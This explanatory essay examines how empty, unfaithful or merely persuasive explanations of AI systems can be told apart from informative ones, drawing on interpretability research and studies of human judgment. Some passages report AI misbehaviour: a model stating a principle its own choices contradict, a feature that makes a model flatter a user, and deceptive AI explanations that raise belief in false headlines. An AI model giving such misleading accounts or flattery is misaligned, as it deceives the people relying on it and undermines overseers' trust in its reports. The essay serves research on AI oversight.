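# How to tell substantive AI explanations from empty ones

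## What makes an explanation of an AI system empty?

An explanation of an AI system should help a reader understand why the system gave an output or what some part of it does. People want these explanations because nobody wrote down the rules that a modern language model follows. Engineers train the model on a vast amount of data, and during training it learns its own ways of solving problems. These methods "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers", according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account of research on the company's Claude models.

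AI now does much of the explaining of AI systems. Models justify their own answers in fluent prose, and other AI tools describe what happens inside them. The people who most need to judge these explanations are the developers, auditors, regulators and professionals who have to decide whether to rely on a system. Some explanations help them predict what the system will do. An empty explanation looks the same but doesn't improve their predictions.

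### What an overseer gets to read

A self-explanation is a model's own account of why it gave an answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) includes in this category both the reasons a model gives for its output and the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, that it writes before answering. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) gives an example of what a good self-explanation must do. A model reads the records of two patients who differ only in age, and predicts heart disease for only one of them. Since age alone changed the prediction, the model's stated reasons should mention age.

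A language model is a neural network, which passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic as long lists of numbers. A neuron is a small unit in a layer that combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number. Activations are the numbers inside the network while it processes a particular input. They change with every input, whereas the settings fixed by training stay the same. A label is a short description of what a neuron responds to, such as "full stops". In 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used its GPT-4 model to write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the vast majority of these labels scored poorly.

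One likely reason is that neurons are hard to label. In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* (2024), Anthropic described how each concept involves many neurons and each neuron contributes to many concepts. Researchers therefore look for patterns across neurons, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the first network's activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes the usual method. An encoder turns a list of activations, h, into another list, z, in which nearly every number is zero. A decoder then reconstructs h by computing b + Dz, where b is a constant offset and each column of the matrix D is a direction in the space of activations. Training penalises the squared distance between h and its reconstruction, and adds a second penalty that keeps z sparse.

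Each of those directions is a feature, and the matching number in z gives its strength in the current input. Neither penalty depends on meaning, so someone, now usually another language model, has to read the passages that activate a feature most and propose a label. Anthropic's best-known example is a feature in its Claude 3 Sonnet model that became active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and other languages, and on a picture of the bridge.

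A label is supposed to hold for a feature wherever it appears, while a description of activations covers only the point at which the network has processed a given word. The tools that write these descriptions are language models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into text, the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, and training rewards them for a close match.

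The researchers tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 by giving it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "had to grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned rabbits repeatedly, and the model went on to end the couplet with "rabbit". They then changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and shifted the model's activations by the difference between the two versions. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. A reader could therefore learn something from the description about what the model was going to do.

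### Plausible, faithful, empty

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the model's output. Most later work relies on this distinction. They gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a reason for it. If the reason is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on a process that never took place, which may be the worst case. They also warned against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since every explanation loses something by simplifying.

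An explanation can be faithful and still be empty. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows how this can happen in systems with two parts, a selector that highlights some words of a text and a predictor that classifies the text from those words alone. By the field's usual standard, the highlights are a faithful explanation, since the predictor provably had access to nothing else. But the selector could choose the class itself and signal it to the predictor in code, for example by highlighting commas for one class and full stops for another. A person who studied the highlights would then see exactly what the predictor used but learn nothing about why the text was classified that way. To test for this possibility, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the positions of the highlights, without the words. On a task of sorting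 news articles into four topics, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time, it matched the systems' decisions 35% to 42% of the time. This result leaves open the possibility that the predictors used such a code but, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledged, does not prove that they did.

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example: the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which a fixed rule gives each number from all the earlier ones. A program that prints 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 before 42 has shown true intermediate results, all of which it needed. Yet few people would accept the list as an explanation of 42, because someone who did not know the rule could not infer it from the list with any certainty, and so could not be sure what the program would print next. Levy and colleagues argue that a model's reasoning trace may be this kind of record.

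The opposite failure is an explanation that is specific and false. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it drives straight on and four women if it swerves. The model chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. The stated principle was not empty, because it implied that the model would drive on in both versions, so the researchers could show that it was wrong.

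Labels and descriptions go wrong in the same way. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on the research behind the Golden Gate Bridge feature, objects that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time this feature is active. The name fits only the strongest examples. In the rabbit case, the description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises reading such descriptions for their themes rather than for single claims. This is sensible, but themes are less specific than details, so a cautious reader makes fewer errors but also learns less.

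An explanation can also be true and specific but redundant, because the reader already knows what it contains. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how a tool that answers questions about activations can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text alone. The answers may be correct, and might be quite useful to an overseer without the transcript, but an overseer who already has it gains nothing from them.

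Other researchers add a third quality to plausibility and faithfulness. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal. Herrewijnen and colleagues prefer actionability, and they suggest that a doctor could weigh a model's reasons as arguments without considering whether they reveal how the model reached its conclusion. That may be a good use of them, but a doctor can learn a lot about a patient from an argument that explains nothing about the model. For example, a doctor who learns why a flat ST segment on a heart trace is a bad sign may still not know how the model will judge the next patient who has one.

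### Four ways to be empty

Some explanations are so general that they would fit any output. The instructions that *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives to an AI judge of feature labels list several examples: "things", "terms", "descriptions" and "important words". Almost any sentence contains important words, so that label does not help a reader predict when the feature will be active. Other labels are less general but still fit many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 features that human experts had labelled and found the label "plural nouns" on 101 of them. A reader can expect a feature with that label to be inactive on a text without plurals, but cannot use the label to tell any of the 101 features from the other 100.

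A circular explanation gives the thing a new name and offers that name as its cause. The standard example is from Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep. *RORA* (2024), a method for grading written rationales, starts from the same problem in AI, where a bad rationale can earn a very high score by restating the answer. An example is "This review is positive because it expresses a positive opinion."

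Naming features can lead to the same mistake. Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on excessive compliments, and called it "sycophantic praise". If we knew only that, "the model flattered the user because its sycophantic-praise feature was active" would be as empty as the explanation in Molière's joke. The name gained some content when the researchers activated the feature artificially and the model began to flatter a user it would normally have corrected.

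An explanation can also be empty because it only restates the input. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, call a rationale vacuous if it merely combines the question and the answer into a statement. For example, a model asked where mushrooms will keep fresh answers "refrigerator" and explains that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. Chen and colleagues count a rationale as informative only for what it adds to such a statement, such as a fact about cold and decay. Restatement is harder to spot when the input is longer. A model could correctly list a patient's age, chest pain, cholesterol and blood pressure, and then give its diagnosis. Every item would be relevant, but the reader would not know which ones had affected the diagnosis.

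An explanation can also be detailed but compatible with every outcome. "The chest pain raised concern, although the normal cholesterol was reassuring, and the prediction reflects the balance of these factors" would fit a diagnosis of heart disease and a finding of no disease equally well. Whether an explanation has this fault can depend on the question it is meant to answer. OpenAI pointed out that a neuron active on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or might be counting sentences. An overseer could use the label "full stops" to predict when the neuron will be active, but not how switching it off would change the model's output.

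### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant with a steady job and a good repayment record. The explanation "the overall profile did not meet our standards" is empty because it doesn't indicate which changes to the application would reverse the refusal. "Debt exceeds 40% of income" is more substantive because it suggests that reducing the debt might reverse it.

The applicant cannot tell from the sentence about the overall profile what would change the decision. Paying off a credit card might, or another year in the job, or a different address, or nothing at all. If the applicant pays off the card and applies again, an approval would fit the explanation, and so would a second refusal. The sentence is also general and circular. It is true, but only in the sense that a refusal means falling short of the bank's standards.

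The sentence about debt lets the applicant predict what would change the decision. The bank would approve the application if the debt fell below 40% of income, but would still refuse it if the applicant moved house without reducing the debt. The explanation may be incomplete, since there could be another obstacle besides the debt. It may also be false. If the model actually reacted to the postcode, an applicant who halves the debt will be refused again and will have good reason to doubt what the bank wrote.

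Models are poor at giving this kind of information about themselves. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) examines cases in which a model names a change to its input that would alter its own answer. By default, models tended to suggest changes that would obviously work. This is like the bank telling the applicant that somebody with no debts and ten times the income would have got the loan. That is true, but the applicant still wouldn't know where refusal ends and approval begins.

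The two sentences from the bank differ in how they affect the applicant's expectations, and the same idea applies to every kind of text described above. An explanation has content to the extent that it changes what a reader expects of the model. For a self-explanation, these are expectations about the model's answers to other inputs; for a label, they are about when a feature will be active or what will happen if someone amplifies it. Lamsiyah and colleagues accordingly treat a feature description as a hypothesis and ask whether it distinguishes the intended property from the alternatives. The idea is closely related to falsifiability, the requirement that a claim exclude some possible observation.

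Faithfulness, as Mayne and colleagues define it, requires more than content. An explanation has content if it changes what readers expect the model to do, but a faithful one should also make them better at predicting the model's answers to similar cases. GPT-5.2's principle about active measures had plenty of content but misled its readers.

How much an explanation tells readers therefore also depends on what they already know. A loan officer who knows the bank's model applies a 40% limit and has the application at hand learns nothing from "debt exceeds 40% of income", but for the applicant it may be the only informative sentence in the rejection letter.

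## Why do people find empty explanations satisfying?

The best-known experiment on empty reasons took place at a photocopier in a New York university library. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) describe how an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, "May I use the xerox machine?" Others heard the request followed by a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The rest heard it followed by "because I have to make copies", which added nothing, since that is what a photocopier is for. Langer and colleagues called this reason "placebic", after the placebo, a pill with no active ingredient.

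The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The favour counted as small if the other person had more pages to copy than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer. The table shows the share of people who agreed.

| | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

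The placebic reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script in which they agree to a favour if given any reason, and that they attend to the reason itself only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

Popular accounts tend to leave out the results for the large favour. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) points out that, across both sizes of favour combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given the placebic reason and 62.5% when given the real one. The 12.5-point gap between the first two figures has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be chance. The famous result for small favours depends on a difference of five people, with 14 out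 of 15 agreeing when given the placebic reason and 9 out of 15 when given none.

Attempts to repeat Langer's photocopier result have not gone well. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) reports three more photocopier experiments, with 82, 42 and 96 people. People complied less often with "because I don't want to wait" than with "because I feel really sick", which suggests they were listening. The two experiments that also used Langer's requests failed to reproduce the original result. Gelman notes, however, that Folkes did not copy the 1978 conditions exactly. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. The behavioural science company Irrational Labs describes a 2018 trial in which Heino and colleagues texted teenagers to remind them to wear an activity monitor. Adding a reason such as "Because your participation is precious" made no reliable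 difference to how long they wore it.

Even if the photocopier result were solid, it would not tell us much about how people judge explanations, because someone might let a stranger go first out of politeness and still think the reason was silly.

### Brain scans, invented disorders and zips

Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked people directly how satisfying they found explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some versions of each explanation also mentioned brain scans and frontal lobe circuits, which were irrelevant to the reasoning.

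The participants were 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations, but the irrelevant neuroscience made the novices and students more satisfied with the bad ones. It did not make the experts more satisfied with the bad explanations, and it made them less satisfied with the good ones.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes this study and repeats it online with 430 people. Again, the neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. But the researchers were more struck by how little anyone preferred the good explanations. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and empty ones 0.20, and some experts gave empty ones a 2 or 3.

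The same team had also run a classroom version between 2008 and 2022, in which 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. In this version, adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and made little difference to the bad one.

Across the literature, irrelevant neuroscience has a real but small effect on how people rate explanations. In *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and found that it raised ratings by a quarter of a standard deviation on average. They also found signs of publication bias, and results varied so much that a new experiment might plausibly find anything from a slight negative effect (−0.22) to a fairly large positive one (0.72). The effect was stronger when people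 rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they reached a mock jury verdict. In a later summary, Bennett and McLaughlin add that the neuroscience does not change what people objectively understand. Pictures of brains seem to have even less effect than text. Michael and colleagues (2013) combined the original data on brain images with ten experiments of their own, and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence on whether people agree with an article.

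Adding a name can also make an explanation more satisfying. In *The explanatory effect of a label*, Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) gave 160 people short stories about odd behaviour. In one, a man called Randy takes a painting from his office because a colleague jokingly told him to. Half the participants learned that Randy had a tendency to imitate others and obey commands. The other half learned that he had "Depathapy", a tendency to do the same things. The researchers had invented the word, but it raised average satisfaction from 3.40 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

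People given the word also thought it more likely that someone else with the same tendency would behave the same way (5.31 against 4.29), although they had no more evidence for this than the other group. So an empty label can make readers more confident in their predictions without making those predictions any better.

People also overestimate how much they understand before anyone explains anything to them. In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* says that participants then wrote a step-by-step account of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.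 It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

People may find empty explanations satisfying because they confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* argues. People rate their own understanding of a thing lower after trying to explain it, and the usual account is that they discover gaps in their knowledge as they write. Meyers and colleagues (2023) cast doubt on this account in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. In three preregistered studies, explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood quite different things. After trying to explain a zip, for example, they claimed to know less about how snow forms. The attempt may just make people more modest in general. Under either account, people's first ratings were a poor guide to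 what they could explain.

### Placebic explanations in software

Eiband and colleagues (2019) applied the photocopier design to software that recommended healthy choices. Some users saw a real explanation of the recommendation and others saw a placebic one. According to Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, both kinds raised users' trust in the system by the same amount. The finding is about self-reported trust, so it doesn't show whether users who saw the real explanation understood the system better.

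Shymanski and colleagues measured both how people felt and how well they performed. They asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best age for various imaginary people to start drawing Social Security, the state pension. Claiming later brings fewer but larger payments, so the best age depends on lifespan and, for couples, on each spouse's entitlement. An online calculator supplied the right answers.

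Each participant worked through ten practice cases and saw the right answer after each. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw a placebic explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The last group saw the answers with an "actionable" explanation. For the same case, this was that the person would live a long time and should therefore wait for larger monthly payments. All participants then worked through ten new cases without explanations.

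On the new cases, the group with actionable explanations was off by 2.52 years on average, the group with none by 2.87 and the placebic group by 3.05. Actionable explanations clearly helped more than placebic ones (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over no explanation was less clear, as it was statistically significant for the bonuses participants earned for accuracy (p = 0.036) but not for the size of their errors (p = 0.073). The placebic group did no better than the group with no explanations. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people learning to solve chess puzzles also did better on tests after actionable explanations than after placebic ones.

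The two groups that received explanations were equally satisfied with the "AI agent" that delivered them. However, two of the three statements behind the satisfaction score were about enjoying the agent, and there is little reason to expect a useful sentence about pensions to be more enjoyable than a useless one. The actionable group gave somewhat higher scores on three other statements about whether the explanations had helped them understand the cases, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.091).

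People who made smaller errors on the test also gave higher scores on those three statements, meaning they thought the explanations had helped them more (the correlation between error and score was −0.32). But participants saw their error and bonus after every test case and filled in the survey at the end, so people who had just earned a good bonus may have credited the explanations regardless of what they contained.

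Participants who read the placebic text were no more satisfied with their practice than those who had read nothing, although Shymanski and colleagues had predicted that they would be. Other experiments they review also complicate Eiband's result. Liu (2021) found that placebic explanations increased trust when people thought a human had made the decision, but not when they thought a machine had. Lee and colleagues (2022) found the same split for comment moderation, where placebic explanations made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. Nourani and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with heatmaps, which highlight parts of the picture, and found that meaningful heatmaps affected users' confidence differently from meaningless ones.

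By contrast, Pias and colleagues found that people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it gave a placebic explanation than when it gave none. Overall, empty text raises trust in software only some of the time. The experiments by Liu and by Lee predate the wide use of chatbots that write like people. People might give a fluent chatbot the benefit of the doubt that participants in those experiments gave only to humans, though neither experiment could test this.

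Explanations of AI systems can also create an illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik and colleagues (2021, also summarised by Shymanski and colleagues) gave people explanations of an AI system's individual decisions, which were not enough to understand the whole system. Participants overrated their understanding, especially those without expertise in the subject, and lowered their ratings after taking a test.

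### Which mechanism does the evidence support?

Langer argued that placebic reasons work because people aren't paying attention, which predicts that they will stop working when people have something to lose. The results for large favours at the photocopier fit that prediction, but the samples were small, and Folkes found that people attended to reasons even for a routine request. Inattention probably helps explain why people accept empty explanations in text they skim. It doesn't explain the results of Weisberg's or Giffin's experiments, where participants' only task was to judge the explanation.

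People may also accept an explanation they haven't followed because pressing for a better one takes too long. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model an explainer who has to find an idea the listener already knows and build from there. If the explainer has N concepts, shares K of them with the listener and tries them in random order, the expected number of attempts is N/(K + 1), or 20 for 100 concepts with four shared. Each failure suggests that the two have less in common than they thought, so at some point it can be rational for the listener to give up and trust the explainer. This is theory rather than evidence about real readers, but it suggests that paying closer attention would not solve the whole problem. Truong and colleagues worry that language models make such trust riskier because they can produce compelling but spurious explanations.

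Another proposal is that readers mistake ease of reading for understanding. This may have a small effect, but it cannot account for most of the experimental results. In its favor, *Explaining without Information* (Hemmatian and Sloman) found that people rate explanations as less natural and less comprehensive when they use an uncommon label, even if the label merely names the thing to be explained. But the label "Depathapy" was unfamiliar to everyone and still made explanations more satisfying. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that people are also more satisfied by longer explanations, which are not usually easier to read.

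Cues of expertise look more promising. Neuroscience is prestigious, and adding it to an explanation has the strongest effect on people who know too little to see that it is irrelevant. According to the summary in *Idea Technology and Ideology*, Weisberg's group found that any reference to the brain was enough, even without jargon. However, authority does not explain the effect of labels. When Giffin and colleagues asked whether experts recognised the disorder and whether a doctor had diagnosed it, the invented name made no significant difference to the answers.

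Their next two experiments suggest a better answer, which is that readers take a name as a sign that somebody has found a cause. Calling the tendency "a condition" did not remove the name's advantage (4.39 against 3.58). But when both versions said that the condition *causes* the tendency, the gap shrank to 4.08 against 3.74 and was no longer significant. Giffin and colleagues suggest that irrelevant science may work the same way, by implying an underlying mechanism. This explanation has the most direct experimental support of those proposed, although all three experiments used stories about strange human behaviour and participants from a single online platform.

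People often have good reason to assume that a name is backed by knowledge. When a doctor names a disease, there is usually a known cause or at least a body of research behind the name. A reader who sees a feature labelled "sycophantic praise" may assume the label has similar backing, but it might only be a language model's guess from a few passages of text.

### What a helpfulness rating is worth

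Ratings do contain some information. Väth's participants preferred real explanations to restatements at every level of expertise. In *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, Lombrozo and Liquin (2023) review evidence that people are more satisfied by explanations they think help them learn something useful. The evidence also suggests that this selectivity can help people learn, though their perceptions are imperfect. A helpfulness rating is therefore best treated as a measure of what someone thinks they have learned. A developer might reasonably use it to find out which explanations people will bother to read.

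People's satisfaction with an explanation is weak evidence that it was informative. In Väth and colleagues' study, ratings varied about as much from one psychological finding to another as they did between good and bad explanations. If two AI systems explain different decisions, the one with the higher average rating may simply have explained decisions that were more pleasant to read about.

Showing people two explanations side by side does not solve this either. Bennett and McLaughlin found that irrelevant neuroscience had a stronger effect when the same people saw material with and without it. *Idea Technology and Ideology* summarises experiments in which people usually chose a good explanation over a bad one, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

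A study that collects ratings can guard against some of this by including a group that reads empty (placebic) text of similar length and style. If that group gives the same ratings, the ratings reflect the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Researchers should also collect ratings before participants find out how well they did, because a good result may lead them to rate the explanation more highly. To learn whether participants understood anything, though, researchers have to test them on new cases, as Shymanski and colleagues did, and count their mistakes.

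## Do plausible explanations help people and AI judges catch wrong answers?

People often ask AI models questions they cannot answer themselves, and have little except the model's explanation to help them decide whether to accept the answer. A good explanation should lead them to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Researchers can test this by mixing right and wrong answers and counting how many of each people accept. Unlike a satisfaction rating, this test measures how often people make mistakes, but it does not show whether an explanation reveals anything about the model.

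### Two ways to accept more answers

Suppose a person or another AI model judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The table shows what the judge might do without explanations and with two kinds of explanation, A and B.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Discriminability (d′) | Bar (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 40 | 60% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Explanation A | 77 | 60 | 58.5% | 0.5 | −0.5 |
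| Explanation B | 77 | 23 | 77% | 1.5 | 0 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each answer strikes the judge as more or less convincing, and that the judge accepts every answer above a certain bar. Right answers are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap. Discriminability is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

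d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is 0.25 and z(0.77) is 0.74. A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting.

Explanation A made the judge less strict, so it accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. Only Explanation B helped the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at right answers would think A and B equally good. Overall accuracy would not reveal much of the problem with A either, because the 17 extra right answers the judge accepted nearly cancel out the 20 extra wrong ones.

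### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a test of this kind with high-school graduates. The questions came from JEE-Bench, a set of mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict.

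Of five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answer. A second also saw the model's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth read a one-sided explanation, written by a different model that was given the answer and told to explain why it was correct. The fifth read a two-sided explanation of why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

The paper reports precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Since half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted is recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision. For reasoning traces, this is 76.0% × 0.421 ÷ 0.579, or about 55%. The table gives the rates for all five groups, and the discriminability and bar calculated from them. Another table in the paper gives acceptance rates that differ from these by about a percentage point.

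| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations really help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support "persuasive" better than "not informative". Traces and one-sided explanations did make people more willing to accept answers. But people who read traces accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones, so they also became better at telling the two apart. Their overall accuracy,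 60.4%, was the same as that of people who read two-sided explanations. Two-sided explanations left people's willingness to accept answers almost unchanged, so people rejected more wrong answers. That would be useful wherever accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one.

Palod and colleagues also write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in their results this share was highest, at 47%, among people who saw no explanation. It was 44% with one-sided explanations, 42% with traces and 41% with two-sided explanations.

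These comparisons are imprecise. Each group gave about 100 verdicts on right answers and 100 on wrong ones, so a difference between two acceptance rates has a standard error of about 7 points, or more if we account for each person giving several verdicts. The increase in right answers accepted after people read traces or one-sided explanations is about twice that. The drop in wrong answers accepted after two-sided explanations is smaller than one standard error, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. The experiment gives some evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept answers, but it isn't precise enough to establish which kinds inform them.

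The participants also said, for each problem, whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 57% of the traces DeepSeek R1 had produced on the way to its answer. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not. The more convincing traces may have misled people, but these figures can't establish that because people rated helpfulness after giving their verdict. Someone who had already decided that an answer was wrong may have called the reasoning unhelpful for that reason.

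### Contradictions, sources and length

A larger experiment gives firmer evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept an AI's answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each person saw answers from an imaginary AI called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

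| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without explanations, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both, and more so with right answers, but people still agreed with wrong answers more often. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65% of the time without an explanation or sources to 28% with an explanation.

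Sources worked better because they lowered agreement with wrong answers while raising it with right ones. They gave people something outside the model's argument to check, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not click. Part of that gap may be because careful people click more. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of links from chatbots.

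Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still agreed with these three answers 70% of the time, even though the explanations refuted them, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The lower rate suggests that readers paid some attention to the content, though the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

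Longer explanations can also make people more confident without making them better judges. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. They measured discriminability by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the score does not depend on the cutoff for accepting an answer. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities they assigned to possible answers, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. It therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

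In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had about nine, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest). Both scores are low partly because the expressions of doubt were unrelated to the model's real confidence. In the cases where the two happened to match, people separated right answers from wrong ones better than they had with ordinary explanations. An "I am not sure" that reflects the model's real confidence may therefore be more useful to a reader than a paragraph of argument. Such statements did not help people find the right answer, since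 most lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's choice. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

Explanations can also make a deliberate falsehood more convincing. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then change their rating. When the AI called a false news headline true, belief in it rose by 0.71 points, and by another 0.32 if the AI added an explanation from GPT-3. When the AI called a true headline false, belief fell by 1.72 points, and by another 0.72 with an explanation.

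Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible. A simpler possibility is that honest explanations often confirmed what people already thought, leaving less room for change. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected, and those who said they knew the subject were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Deceptive explanations for false headlines were less persuasive when their premises would not have established the conclusion even if true. These results are for headlines. The trivia questions in the same experiment are less reliable, since the paper's own example counts "The black box in a plane is black" as true, when flight recorders are bright orange.

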